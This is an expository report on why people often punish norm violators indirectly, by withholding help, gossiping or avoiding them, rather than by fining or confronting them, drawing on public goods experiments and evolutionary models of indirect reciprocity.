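# Direct and Indirect Punishment of Norm Violators: Why People Often Withhold Help or Damage a Reputation Instead of Retaliating

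## What direct and indirect punishment are

A social norm is a shared rule about how to behave, such as waiting one's turn in a queue or paying one's part of a common bill. Police don't enforce most norms. People who follow them do so partly because others make breaking them unpleasant, either directly or indirectly. Direct punishment means penalizing a violator by confronting, reprimanding or fining them, at some sacrifice or risk to oneself. Indirect punishment means sanctioning a violator without confrontation, by withholding help, lowering their reputation or avoiding them.

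In NYU Abu Dhabi's *The Unexpected Outcomes of Direct and Indirect Punishment*, the economist Nikos Nikiforakis illustrates the difference with the example of a rude colleague. Telling him to stop is direct punishment, and not inviting him to the next party is indirect punishment. Telling him off makes it clear that he broke a norm and can lead to reconciliation, but it takes time and energy, and he may retaliate. Not inviting him is easy and safe, but he may never learn the reason. When people can do either, they often choose indirect punishment, and direct punishment becomes rarer, which economists call crowding out.

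### Withheld help, gossip and avoidance

The three indirect forms of punishment are withholding help, gossip and avoidance. Withholding help removes a benefit the refuser would otherwise have provided, so it harms the violator only if they need something. A person who gossips tells someone else about the offence while the violator is absent, and the damage depends on what the listeners then do. Avoidance deprives the violator of company and the benefits that come with it. Avoidance by a whole group is usually called exclusion or ostracism.

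Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, class gossip, exclusion and avoidance as indirect because people can do them behind the offender's back, which makes retaliation less likely. They also note that gossip may spread slowly and that an offender whom people only avoid may carry on as before, whereas a confrontation can stop the behaviour immediately. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) uses the same classification.

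In practice, these forms of punishment overlap. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, quote a description of British mining towns during the 1984 strike, where communities boycotted the shops and cinemas of people who supported the strike-breaking union, expelled them from football teams and choirs, and made them sing alone in chapel. These sanctions were severe, although nobody in the account fined or struck anyone.

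### Two meanings of "indirect punishment"

Some authors use "indirect punishment" differently. In *Indirect Punishment and Generosity towards Strangers* (Ule, Schram and colleagues, 2009), "indirect" describes whom the violation harmed. A person punishes indirectly by paying to hurt someone who was unkind to others, and the sanction itself can be direct, such as a fine.

*The nature of human altruism* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) describes a game that shows how the two usages differ. One player receives 100 units of money and may share them with a second player who has none. An onlooker with 50 units sees the division and can pay to reduce the first player's earnings by three units for each unit spent. Fifty-five percent of onlookers paid to fine players who gave away less than half. Ule and colleagues would call this indirect punishment because the onlooker was not the victim. In the usage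 adopted here, it is direct punishment, specifically third-party punishment, because the onlooker imposes a fine and pays for it.

| Act | Usage adopted here | Usage of Ule and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A group member pays to fine someone who exploited the group | Direct | Direct |
| An onlooker pays to fine someone who was unkind to a stranger | Direct (third-party) | Indirect |
| An onlooker refuses to help someone who was unkind to a stranger | Indirect | A withheld reward, not a punishment |
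| The insulted person stops inviting the rude colleague | Indirect | Not indirect, since the victim responds |

From here on, "indirect" refers to how the violator is sanctioned, not to who the victim was. Laboratory fines are harder to classify because they usually pass through a computer between people who never learn each other's names, so they involve no confrontation in the ordinary sense. They count as direct punishment because the punisher pays to take something away from the violator, and they are called costly punishment. A player who assigns such a fine risks much less than a passenger who scolds a stranger on a train.

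### The public goods game

Most experimental work on fines uses the public goods game. *When reputation matters, punishment may be reduced to the extreme cases* (Max Planck Society, 2006) describes a version in which four players each have one euro and decide whether to put it into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, whether or not they gave. If everyone gives, the pot of 4 euros becomes 8 and each player ends with 2. If one player keeps the euro, the pot of 3 euros becomes 6 and each player receives 1.50. The three contributors then end with 1.50 euros each, and the free rider, who still has the original euro, ends with 2.50.

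A contributed euro brings its giver back only 50 cents. Keeping it therefore pays better whatever the others do, and if all four players reason this way, each ends with 1.00, half of what they could have had. In general form, a player who starts with *y* and contributes *g* earns

*y* − *g* + *a* × (the sum of all contributions),

where *a* is what each player gets back from every unit in the pot. With *n* players, the dilemma exists whenever *a* is below 1 while *n* × *a* is above 1. Giving then costs the giver and enriches the group. In the euro example *a* is 0.5.

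Fehr and Gächter added a second stage to the game. Their players were in groups of four and received 20 tokens a round, and *a* was 0.4. After seeing how much each of the others had contributed, a player could assign punishment points to any of them. Each point removed a tenth of the target's earnings from the first stage. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three points cost 4, and ten points, which removed all of the target's earnings for the round, cost 30.

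If all four players contribute everything, each earns 32 tokens. If one contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the free rider earns 44 and the others earn 24 each. Three tokens are enough to make free riding unprofitable: if each contributor spends one token to assign the free rider one point, the free rider loses 13.2 tokens and ends with 30.8, slightly less than the 32 from contributing. But a player who cares only about money and won't meet the free rider again has no reason to spend even one token. Free riders who expect the others to act this way won't fear fines, so standard theory predicts no fines and no contributions.

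The 112 students who took part in Zurich behaved otherwise. Each played ten rounds with fines and ten without. For 72 of them the computer re-mixed the groups every round, and the other 40 stayed in fixed groups. The longer working-paper version, Fehr and Gächter's *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999), gives these average contributions out of 20 tokens:

| Groups | All rounds, no fines | All rounds, with fines | Last round, no fines | Last round, with fines |
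|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-mixed each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round with fines, 82.5 percent of the players in fixed groups contributed everything they had, while 53 percent of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without fines. Players received more punishment points the further their contribution fell below the average of the others, and most players fined for giving less than everything raised their contribution in the next round.

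In the first round, groups that could fine earned roughly 40 percent less than groups that could not, since both the fees and the fines destroy money. With fixed membership, groups that could fine earned more from the fourth round on, while re-mixed groups took nine rounds to reach that point. By the tenth round, the advantage was about 20 percent in fixed groups and 10 percent in re-mixed ones. Fines therefore raised earnings only after the threat had become credible, and a cheaper sanction with the same effect on contributions would have left everyone better off.

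*Punish or perish?* (Sigmund, 2007) reviews another experiment, which Fehr and Gächter published in 2002. Players went through six rounds without fines and then six with them. Contributions fell during the first six rounds and rose after fines were introduced. Groups changed every round and nobody met the same person twice, so a punisher could not profit from a free rider's improvement. Elster (2005) explains that someone else profits, since A pays to punish B, and B later behaves better towards C. Fehr and Gächter called this altruistic punishment.

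### Second-order free riding

If C benefits when A bears the expense of punishing, C has a reason to leave the punishing to A. In the three-token example, a contributor who assigns no point saves a token and still shares in the free rider's later contributions. Contributing to the common good but leaving the expense of punishing to others is called second-order free riding.

Sigmund explains that over many generations the problem can undo cooperation altogether. In a population where everybody contributes and punishes, free riders cannot spread because the majority punishes them heavily, but people who contribute without punishing can. They do as well as the punishers when there is nobody to punish, and slightly better whenever a free rider appears, because they give up nothing to punish. Their share grows until too few punishers remain to deter free riders, who then displace both kinds of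 contributor. Punishing the non-punishers only moves the problem up a level, to people who punish free riders but not non-punishers. It is also unclear how punishment could start, since a few punishers among many free riders would have to give up a lot to punish them, with hardly any effect on the majority.

### The helping game

Refusing help seems to avoid this difficulty, and the helping game shows why. The experimenter pairs players at random and makes one the donor and the other the recipient. The donor learns something about how the recipient behaved as a donor in earlier rounds, then decides whether to give up some of their own payoff to give the recipient a larger benefit. Because the pairs keep changing, the recipient normally has no chance to return the help or retaliate for a refusal. Indirect reciprocity can still develop, in which people help or refuse someone according to how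 that person has treated others.

Ule and colleagues used a version of the game with three options. Helping cost the donor 200 units and gave the recipient 250, passing changed nothing for either, and hurting cost the donor 50 and took 250 from the recipient. A donor who meets a notoriously unhelpful recipient can therefore pass, which denies that person 250 units and saves the donor the 200 that helping would have cost. Compared with helping, hurting leaves the recipient 500 units worse off, twice as much as passing does, but it costs the donor 50 units more than passing. Because passing costs the donor nothing, second-order free riders cannot save anything by leaving this form of punishment to others.

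Refusing to help can still damage the donor's own reputation. Under image scoring, observers count only how often a person has helped, so someone who refuses a cheat looks just as bad as someone who refuses a reliable helper, and may be denied help later. Under a standing rule, refusing a person with a bad reputation does not harm one's own, but observers need more information because they have to know why that person deserved the refusal.

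### Punishment, thrift or dislike

Refusing help is also hard to interpret because it costs the donor nothing and can even leave them better off. A player who pays to reduce a free rider's earnings has plainly acted against the free rider. A donor who refuses to give may be punishing the recipient, but may also want to keep the money or not want to do favours for someone unpleasant.

Thrift can explain many refusals to help, even when the recipient has done nothing wrong. In an experiment reported by Fehr and Fischbacher, donors helped in 37 percent of cases when they could not gain a reputation by helping, and in 74 percent when they could. To distinguish punishment from thrift, researchers usually compare how often people help violators and others in the same situation. If violators receive less help, thrift alone cannot explain the difference, because helping takes the same money or effort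 in both cases. Fehr and Fischbacher describe this pattern in a helping game played after a public goods game, where donors were significantly less likely to help recipients who had just failed to contribute. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (2016) reports that passers-by in the railway station experiments helped litterers far less often than people who had not littered.

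The comparison does not rule out dislike as the motive. People who refuse to help a cheat only because they dislike him produce the same gap in the figures as people who want to punish him. Gossip is similarly ambiguous, because the same remark can warn a friend and damage the violator's reputation. Molho and colleagues hold that people often intend such acts to harm the violator, which seems plausible, but counting refusals cannot establish it. Here, a refusal counts as indirect punishment when it responds to a violation and leaves the violator worse off than a non-violator would have been. Showing that the person who refused meant to punish requires separate evidence about motives.

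### Proposed explanations

The simplest explanation for why people prefer indirect punishment is that it takes less effort or money. Confronting a violator takes effort, and the punisher must pay a fee to impose a fine, but refusing to help requires neither. If this difference determines the choice, people should refuse help even in an anonymous laboratory where nobody can retaliate, and they should return to fines as fines get cheaper to impose.

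If people instead avoid direct punishment because they fear retaliation, or counter-punishment, they should rarely use it when the offender is powerful or when the offence is grave enough to suggest a dangerous person. Their preference for indirect sanctions should also weaken when they are safe from retaliation. Nikiforakis leans towards this explanation.

Concern for their own reputation could lead people to punish either directly or indirectly. In the four studies of *How reputation does (and does not) drive people to punish without looking* (2023), observers rewarded punishers, and people punished more when others could see it, which should favour open confrontation. Reputation explains a preference for indirect punishment only if observers think worse of people who confront a violator than of people who quietly withhold help. If so, people should confront violators less often when others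 are watching.

Emotion may explain why people punish even when they have nothing to gain. Fehr and Gächter asked 33 people who had not played the game to imagine meeting a group member who had given 2 francs to the common project when the others gave between 14 and 18. Their median anger rating was 6 on a seven-point scale, and it fell to 4 when the others had given between 3 and 7. If emotion drives punishment, punishment should follow the strength of the feeling more closely than the price of the sanction. If anger also makes people more likely to confront a violator and disgust makes them more likely to keep their distance, the emotion they feel should predict which sanction they choose.

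Metanorms, the shared rules about whether and how people should respond to a violation, may also affect how people punish. People may gossip about a violator or stay away because those around them consider a public scolding ruder than the offence. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (2021) starts from the expectation that societies differ in how much they approve of confrontation. If metanorms govern the choice, people from places with different rules should punish differently even when they have as much to lose and face the same risk of retaliation.

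## Models that compare withholding help with paying to punish

A donor in the helping game saves money by refusing to help a cheat, so nobody gains by leaving the refusing to others. But refusals may still fail to prevent cheating, because those who refuse may damage their own reputations and losing help may not hurt free riders enough to deter them. Theorists study both problems with evolutionary models, in which a strategy spreads when the people who follow it earn more than others. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, the few who behave differently earn less.

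### Losing aid as the penalty for free riding

Panchanathan and Boyd (2004), in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, modelled groups of *n* people who go through two stages. In the first, each person decides whether to contribute to a common project. Contributing costs *C* and produces a benefit *B* that the other members share. The second stage is mutual aid. In each period, one randomly chosen member needs help, and each of the others can give that person *b* at a cost of *c*, where *b* > *c*. Another period follows with probability *w*, so this stage lasts 1/(1 − *w*) periods on average.

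The model has three types of people. Defectors neither contribute nor help. Cooperators contribute and help anyone in need. Shunners contribute but help only people in good standing. With probability *e*, a Cooperator or Shunner who means to help fails, for example because of illness. Everyone starts in good standing, and people who don't contribute lose it for life. Contributors who fail to help someone in good standing also lose it, even if they failed by accident, but they regain it by helping somebody later. Refusing to help someone in bad standing doesn't harm a person's own standing.

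A Defector among Shunners saves *C* but never receives aid. Shunners can therefore resist Defectors if mutual aid is worth more than the contribution:

((*n* − 1)/*n*) × ((1 − *e*)/(1 − *w*)) × (1 − *we*) × (*b* − *c*) > *C*.

The term *b* − *c* is the net gain from one exchange of aid. The other terms give the number of exchanges a Shunner can expect, after allowing for accidents and for the aid a Shunner misses while in bad standing. In one of Panchanathan and Boyd's examples, *n* = 100, *w* = 0.95, *e* = 0.05, *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and *C* = 5. Mutual aid lasts 20 periods on average and is worth 17.9, more than three times the contribution. If it lasted only five periods, it would be worth 4.5, less than the contribution, and free riders would do better. Six periods would be worth 5.4, just enough to favor contributing.

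The second-order free rider in this model is the Cooperator, who contributes but never sanctions anyone. Suppose that Ann means to help a neighbour but falls ill, loses her good standing, and needs help herself in the next period. A Cooperator gives up *c* to help her, while a Shunner refuses and keeps *c*. Refusing Ann doesn't harm the Shunner's standing, so the Shunner loses no later aid and the Cooperator gains nothing by helping. Rare Cooperators therefore do worse than Shunners whenever *w* × *e* × *c* is above zero, which only requires that mutual aid can last more than one period, that accidents happen and that helpers give something up.

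Such accidents make refusals to help more stable, but they undermine fines. Somebody has to pay to fine Ann, and second-order free riders gain by leaving this to others.

Refusing to help still hurts the group, because each neighbour who turns Ann away saves *c* while she loses *b*, which is larger. Stability also doesn't depend on *B*, the value of the common project. The threat of losing aid can therefore make people contribute whenever they would lose more by going without aid than by contributing, even if the contribution leaves the group worse off.

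Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objected that the model leaves out people who accept aid but never give any. In his simplified version, cooperation breaks down once such people appear. Under the original standing rule, however, they would lose their good standing the first time they refused someone. In the example above, they would collect about 1.9 units of aid, while a Shunner gains 17.9 after subtracting what it gives up to help others. The objection is stronger where refusals go unnoticed, because Panchanathan and Boyd assume that everyone in a group knows the others' history.

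The model also doesn't explain how people first came to refuse aid to those who don't contribute. Panchanathan and Boyd consider a population of Reciprocators, who practise mutual aid but ignore the common project. A few Shunners join and refuse to help the Reciprocators because none of them contributed. The Reciprocators see these refusals as unjustified and stop helping the Shunners, who lose most of the aid they could have had. Shunners can spread among Defectors if like-minded people have even a slight tendency to end up in the same groups. To spread among Reciprocators, they need a stronger tendency, and the longer mutual aid lasts, the stronger that tendency has to be.

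### Why people who refuse help need standing

Shunners succeed because refusing to help someone in bad standing doesn't damage their own standing. This would not hold if observers counted only helpful acts, as they do under image scoring. *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability* (Murase, 2024) uses a method that makes the reason clear.

Suppose people know each other's reputations, which are either good or bad, and the community gives a donor the wrong reputation with probability *m*. People need help once, on average, between turns as donor, so a good reputation is worth *b*. Under image scoring, a donor who helps gets a good reputation with probability 1 − *m*, and a donor who refuses gets one only by mistake, with probability *m*. Helping therefore brings an expected gain of (1 − 2*m*) × *b*.

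Under image scoring, a donor gains the same expected aid by helping a cheat as by helping an honest recipient, because the rule ignores who the recipient was. If that aid is worth more than *c*, donors do best by helping everyone, including cheats, and if it is worth less, they do best by helping no one. Since donors have no reason to treat cheats differently, refusals can't deter cheating. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *m* = 0.1, a donor who refuses a cheat saves 1 but gives up 2.4 in expected aid. Under a standing rule, the donor saves 1 without giving up any expected aid.

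Panchanathan and Boyd had already shown in *A tale of two defectors* (2003) that indirect reciprocity can't be based on image scoring once people make errors, but that it is stable when based on standing.

Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, evaluated all 1,048,576 combinations of a rule for acting and a rule for judging that use both players' reputations and actions. They tested them in the helping game and other two-person dilemmas. In every combination that was both highly stable and highly cooperative, people in good standing helped the good and refused the bad, and observers approved of exactly the conduct that the rule for acting prescribed.

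Forgiving versions of standing, under which a donor may help a person in bad standing without blame, are stable in the helping game. They fail in some games where each player does best by matching the other's choice, because people who cooperate with everyone can spread there. A stricter version, called consistent standing, is stable in all the dilemmas. Under this rule, donors in good standing must refuse to help people in bad standing or lose their own good standing, while donors in bad standing can recover by helping anyone.

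It is uncertain whether people judge refusals this way. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, describe human behaviour as largely consistent with the principles behind the successful rules, but report mixed evidence on whether observers accept a justified refusal as justified. If they don't, people who refuse to help a cheat damage their own reputations.

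Refusing to help is also less precise when help goes to a whole group. In the public goods game, a player can't deny a free rider the benefit of a contribution without denying it to everyone else. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, studied groups of three and found 128 pairs of rules and strategies that kept cooperation high even when pooling brought only a small gain. These pairs share the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt," which means that a player in good standing stops contributing as soon as one of the other two has a bad reputation, so the innocent third player loses as well. With 12 of the 128 pairs, the group can also get stuck in a state where almost everyone has a bad reputation and few contribute.

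### Why fines seldom raise average payoffs

*Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2009) compares refusing help with imposing fines in a single model. A donor can help, which costs the donor *c* and gives the recipient *b*, refuse, which changes nothing for either, or pay a fee *α* to fine the recipient *β*. Observers then rate the donor as good or bad based on the donor's action and the recipient's reputation. The whole community adopts the same rating, which is wrong with probability *m*.

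A donor can help, refuse or fine a recipient, whose reputation is either good or bad. That makes six cases, and since each can be judged good or bad, there are 64 possible rules of judgement. Ohtsuki and colleagues combined each rule with all nine ways of acting and found that only two ways of acting could sustain help. Donors help people with good reputations in both, and either refuse or fine people with bad ones.

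The fining strategy requires a strict rule of judgement, under which a donor who refuses to help a person with a bad reputation without fining them also gets a bad reputation and risks a fine. This risk gives donors a reason to pay the fee for fining rather than free ride on others' fines.

As explained above, refusals are stable if (1 − 2*m*) × *b* is larger than *c*. With fines, someone with a bad reputation loses *b* in help and *β* in fines, so fines are stable if (1 − 2*m*) × (*b* + *β*) is larger than both *c* and *α*. Because fines add *β* to the loss, they can sustain help when reputations are too unreliable for refusals to do so.

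They also waste more. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, people earn on average

(1 − *m*) × (*b* − *c*) with refusals, and

(1 − *m*) × (*b* − *c*) − *m* × (*α* + *β*) with fines.

The additional loss comes from misjudging people. Once everyone follows the rule, only people the community has misjudged have bad reputations, so every fine punishes someone who did nothing wrong. Refusing to help punishes the same people but causes a smaller loss.

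Ohtsuki and colleagues give an example in which *b* is 2, *c* is 1, *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 2. Their formulas lead to these average payoffs:

| Wrong reputations (*m*) | Refusals | Fines | Nobody helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 27% | Not stable | 0.06 | 0 |
| 35% | Not stable | −0.23 | 0 |

Refusals are best as long as the community gets fewer than 25 percent of reputations wrong. Fines are best only between 25 and about 28.6 percent. Above that, people would be better off if nobody helped or fined anyone, yet fines remain stable up to 37.5 percent. Raising the fine to 2.5 eliminates the range in which fines are best, because a larger fine also does more damage to people whom the community has misjudged.

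A population won't necessarily adopt the better rule, and it can keep using fines for a long time even though they make it poorer. Ohtsuki and colleagues therefore also simulated two groups, one that refused help and one that fined, whose members could switch if people in the other group earned more. The more profitable rule quickly prevailed, which makes it plausible that communities would come to rely on refusing help, provided that people can compare groups and leave.

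### When reputations are unknown

The case against fines depends on how reputation information is flawed. In *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, Kim and Murase (2025) studied a community where reputations are almost never wrong but are sometimes unknown. Donors and observers identify a recipient's reputation with probability *q*. Otherwise they treat the recipient as unknown, and donors help unknown recipients just as they help good ones.

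Consider a donor who faces a recipient with a good reputation. If the donor helps, they pay *c* and keep their good reputation. When they later need help themselves they receive *b*, whether or not others can identify them, so they end with *b* − *c*. If the donor refuses, they save *c* but get a bad reputation. They then receive *b* only if others can't identify them, which is worth (1 − *q*) × *b*. Helping pays better if

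*b* − *c* > (1 − *q*) × *b*, which simplifies to *q* × *b* > *c*.

Now suppose that donors fine people with bad reputations. A donor who refused to help still receives *b* if unidentified, but loses *β* if identified, and so expects (1 − *q*) × *b* − *q* × *β*. Helping pays better if

*b* − *c* > (1 − *q*) × *b* − *q* × *β*, which simplifies to *q* × (*b* + *β*) > *c*.

Donors must also be willing to pay the fee. A donor who fines someone with a bad reputation keeps their own good reputation and ends with *b* − *α*. A donor who only refuses to help gets a bad reputation and expects (1 − *q*) × *b* − *q* × *β*. Paying the fee is worthwhile if *q* × (*b* + *β*) > *α*. The two conditions match Kim and Murase's result that *q* × (*b* + *β*) must exceed the larger of *c* and *α*.

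Suppose *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *q* = 0.25, so that people can identify one recipient in four. Without fines, *q* × *b* is 0.75, which is less than *c*. A donor who helps ends with 2 and a donor who refuses expects 2.25, so donors stop helping. With a fine of *β* = 2, *q* × (*b* + *β*) is 1.25, which is more than *c*. A donor who refuses then expects 1.75, so helping leaves the donor better off. Donors will impose the fine as long as the fee for doing so is below 1.25.

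These fines waste almost nothing because donors rarely have to impose them. The threat of a fine gives everyone a reason to help, and the community hardly ever assigns a wrong reputation, so almost nobody has a bad one. In the model of Ohtsuki and colleagues, by contrast, mistakes keep giving people bad reputations, so donors keep having to fine them.

Help can remain stable even when others see only some of a donor's acts. Kim and Murase also studied this case, in which an unseen act leaves the donor's reputation unchanged. If others see one act in four, a refusal is only a quarter as likely to damage the donor's reputation, but a bad reputation lasts four times as long, so the expected loss is the same. With *b* = 3, a bad reputation leads to a loss of 12 instead of 3, and a one-in-four chance of losing 12 is an expected loss of 3. Help therefore remains stable whenever *b* is larger than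 *c*, and fines are unnecessary. This holds only if people stay in the community long enough for their reputations to affect how others treat them.

Murase's 2024 model concerns people who disguise a refusal as help. If reputations are otherwise accurate and observers recognize one refusal in four, the arithmetic for helping is the same as above: with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, refusals alone fail and a fine of 2 makes help stable. Kim and Murase compare five such problems:

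| Problem | Must help be worth more relative to its cost? | Do fines improve matters? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees some acts, and the old reputation stays | No | Not needed |
| People can't always identify a recipient's reputation | Yes | Yes |
| Observers mistake a refusal for help | Yes | Yes |
| The community assigns a wrong reputation | Yes | No |
| A donor means to help but fails | Yes | No |

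Fines work well when errors let guilty people escape, and badly when errors give innocent people a bad reputation. Help is harder to sustain when several kinds of error occur together. If donors fail to help 10 percent of the time, observers mistake 10 percent of refusals for help, and the community assigns 10 percent of reputations wrongly, a formula from Glynatsi and colleagues implies that help must be worth at least 1.54 times its cost to be sustained under two of the best-known standing rules.

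These calculations assume that everyone agrees on who has a good reputation. If people disagree, a refusal to help that one observer considers justified looks like meanness to another. When Ohtsuki and colleagues let individuals make their own errors, the resulting disagreements could destroy cooperation. Cooperation survived if people talked to each other often enough to bring their opinions back into line. In these models, gossip therefore harms the violator and also creates the agreement that refusals depend on.

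### Two cases in which fines do better

*Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2026) challenges the view that fines are wasteful. Its model contains people who never help, people who always help and reciprocators. Reciprocators who received help in the previous round help the next person regardless of reputation. The others help people with good reputations and fine those with bad ones. As long as the population includes people who never help, only reciprocators have good reputations, so people who always help also risk fines.

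With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 and no fines, the population settles at half reciprocators and half defectors, and the average payoff is 0.75. If reciprocators can pay 0.5 to impose a fine of 1.5, their share rises to about 70 percent. Sasaki and Uchida's formulas then give an average payoff of about 1.13, after subtracting all fees and fines. But while reciprocators spread without fines however few they are at first, with fines they die out if they start at less than about 18 percent of the population, because they have to fine so many defectors.

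This contradicts Ohtsuki and colleagues less than it seems to. Reputations in the model are never mistaken and defectors never disappear, so many fines fall on people who really do refuse to help. The fines also improve on a poor starting point. The average payoff would be 2 if everyone helped, as they would under a standing rule with accurate reputations.

Sasaki and Uchida would reply that such a population is fragile. When there are no defectors, people who help everyone earn as much as people who keep track of reputations, and slightly more if keeping track takes any effort. These indiscriminate helpers can spread unnoticed and leave the population open to defectors. Accidents prevent this in Panchanathan and Boyd's model by making it a disadvantage to help everyone, while defectors prevent it in Sasaki and Uchida's. Whether a population can rely on refusals alone therefore depends partly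 on whether people save more by refusing help than they lose by keeping track of reputations.

*Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2025) uses "indirect" in the other sense, to mean punishment by someone the violator did not harm. Both sanctions it compares are fines, which this report counts as direct punishment, and nobody in the model can sanction by refusing help. Simulated players on a grid chose whether to cooperate with their eight neighbours and copied neighbours who earned more. In one version, punishers fined defectors among their own neighbours. In the other, they fined defectors among the sixteen players one step further away, who had not harmed them.

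Fining more distant players worked better than fining neighbours only when both the fee and the fine were low. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1, and without fines no one would have cooperated. With a fine of 0.2, fining distant players produced more cooperation if the fee was below 0.04, but none once the fee passed 0.1. Fining neighbours preserved some cooperation up to a fee of 0.15. With a fee of 0.03, eliminating defection required a fine of 0.66 on distant players but only 0.26 on neighbours.

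The difference comes from how many players each punisher can reach. When punishers surround a cluster of defectors, more of them can fine the defectors at its edge if they can punish from a distance than if they can punish only their immediate neighbors. But each punisher then also has more defectors to fine, so the total it pays grows quickly as the fee for each fine rises. The simulations therefore support third-party punishment when the fee is low, but they don't show whether refusing help works better than paying to punish.

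### What the models can show about people

All of these models leave out counter-punishment, so a donor who fines someone pays the fee but doesn't risk retaliation. Refusing help still does better than fining in much of this work, so fear of retaliation isn't needed to explain why a community might do better with refusals. A realistic risk of retaliation would increase the donor's expected losses from fining and make refusals even more attractive.

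But people would not necessarily adopt a rule just because it is stable. Glynatsi and colleagues list some stable rules under which a person with a bad reputation recovers it by paying a fee to fine someone with a good one. They interpret the fee as the price of an apology, but it is hard to imagine a community in which harming an innocent person counts as making amends.

The models can show which rules could persist, and under what conditions, if successful behaviour spreads. They predict that communities will do better by refusing help when reputations are widely known and mostly correct, and that fines will be more useful when offenders are hard to identify or good at hiding what they did. They can't show what people feel when they meet a cheat, or whether someone who could either refuse help or pay to fine the cheat would choose to refuse.

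## Laboratory games that offer both fines and refusals of help

In most experiments on costly punishment, players can respond to a free rider only by fining them. A few experiments also let players refuse to help the free rider, so researchers can see which sanction people choose and whether they fine less when they have an alternative.

### Fines in groups where reputations matter

Losing help can deter free riders even when nobody can fine them. Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, describes an experiment in which groups of six alternated between a public goods game and a helping game. Players kept the same pseudonym in both, so donors could refuse people who had not contributed. Contributions stayed high for 16 rounds. When the experimenters announced that only public goods rounds would follow, contributions collapsed. In another experiment,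 each player had two pseudonyms, and donors in the helping game would recognize only one of them. Players contributed far more under that one.

The evolutionary biologist Manfred Milinski and the economist Bettina Rockenbach predicted that players who could both fine others and refuse to help them would stop fining after several rounds, because refusing costs less (*Egoism May Facilitate Cooperation*, MaxPlanckResearch, 2008). They tested this in 2006 with students at the University of Erfurt, who played 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of eight. Before each round, every player chose between two versions of the game.

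| | Version with fines | Version without fines |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | Fines and reputation | Reputation only |
| Experiment 2 | Fines only | Neither |

Sigmund explains that in the versions with reputation, several rounds of the helping game followed each public goods round. Donors could then refuse to help people who had not contributed.

The Max Planck Society reports that about 70 percent of the players in both experiments began in the version without fines. Milinski guessed that they might simply have wanted to avoid punishment. In the first experiment they had good reason to stay, because they could discipline free riders at no expense by refusing to help them. But over later rounds, more and more players moved to the version that also allowed fines.

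Players in the version with both fines and reputation fined each other only about a third as much as players who had fines but no reputation, and the risk of a fine kept falling. When they did fine free riders, the fines were harsher and went mostly to players who persistently refused to contribute. This version also produced larger contributions than any of the other three.

The number of fines fell by two thirds when players could also refuse help, which suggests that refusals replaced many fines. But players also contributed more when their reputations were at stake, so part of the drop may have occurred because there were fewer free riders to fine. The remaining fines were harsher, which fits both explanations. Players may have punished milder offenders by refusing them help, or the fear of losing help may have reformed those offenders so that only the stubborn ones remained. Players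 also chose which version to join, and those who chose fines combined with reputation may have differed from those who chose fines alone.

It is hard to argue that players wanted to abolish fines, because they moved towards the version with fines when they could have stayed in the one with reputation only. In an earlier experiment that Milinski describes, players also moved towards fines over 20 rounds, but their only alternative was a game with no sanctions. Rockenbach and Milinski's players moved towards fines even though they could already sanction free riders at no cost.

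A player may join a group that allows fines because the threat makes everyone else contribute, and leave the fining to others. Joining therefore shows that people were willing to live under the threat of fines, but is weaker evidence that they would pay to fine anyone. One plausible reason for keeping the threat is that the worst offenders, whom no donor will help anyway, lose nothing from another refusal but can still lose money to a fine.

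### Passing and hurting in the helping game

In Rockenbach and Milinski's experiment, players fined and refused help at different stages. In the helping game that Ule and colleagues used, donors chose between fining and refusing help in a single decision. The 140 participants played 100 rounds in 14 separate groups of ten. They were anonymous, and each was the donor in about half of the rounds. Donors always saw the last three decisions the recipient had made as a donor. For a small price, they could also see what the recipient had known about the other person when making those decisions.

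In eight groups, hurting was harmful, with the donor paying 50 francs (the experiment's currency) and the recipient losing 250. In the other six, hurting was only symbolic. The donor still paid 50 francs, but the recipient lost nothing. Any difference between the two sets of groups should therefore come from the recipient's loss.

Donors chose to hurt in 3.4 percent of decisions when hurting was harmful and in 1.1 percent when it was symbolic. When they met a recipient who had been unkind to others, they passed more often than they hurt, even though the fine was cheap, with a fee-to-fine ratio of 1 to 5.

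Fear of counter-punishment probably wasn't the reason, since recipients could not identify the donor. The 50 francs may have deterred donors, and so may the knowledge that later donors would see on their record that they had hurt someone.

Players fine much more often in public goods games than donors did in this experiment. Ule and colleagues suggest that this is because a fine is the only act in public goods games that a player can aim at one person. This would explain why people fine so rarely when they can refuse help to particular people. But the games also differ in their payoffs, and donors in this experiment could always pass, so the experiment did not test how much more they would have hurt others without that option.

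### How rare fines changed who earned most

Harmful fines did not make people more helpful. Donors helped in 61.2 percent of decisions when fines were harmful and in 60.0 percent when they were symbolic, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Harmful fines did change how much different kinds of players earned.

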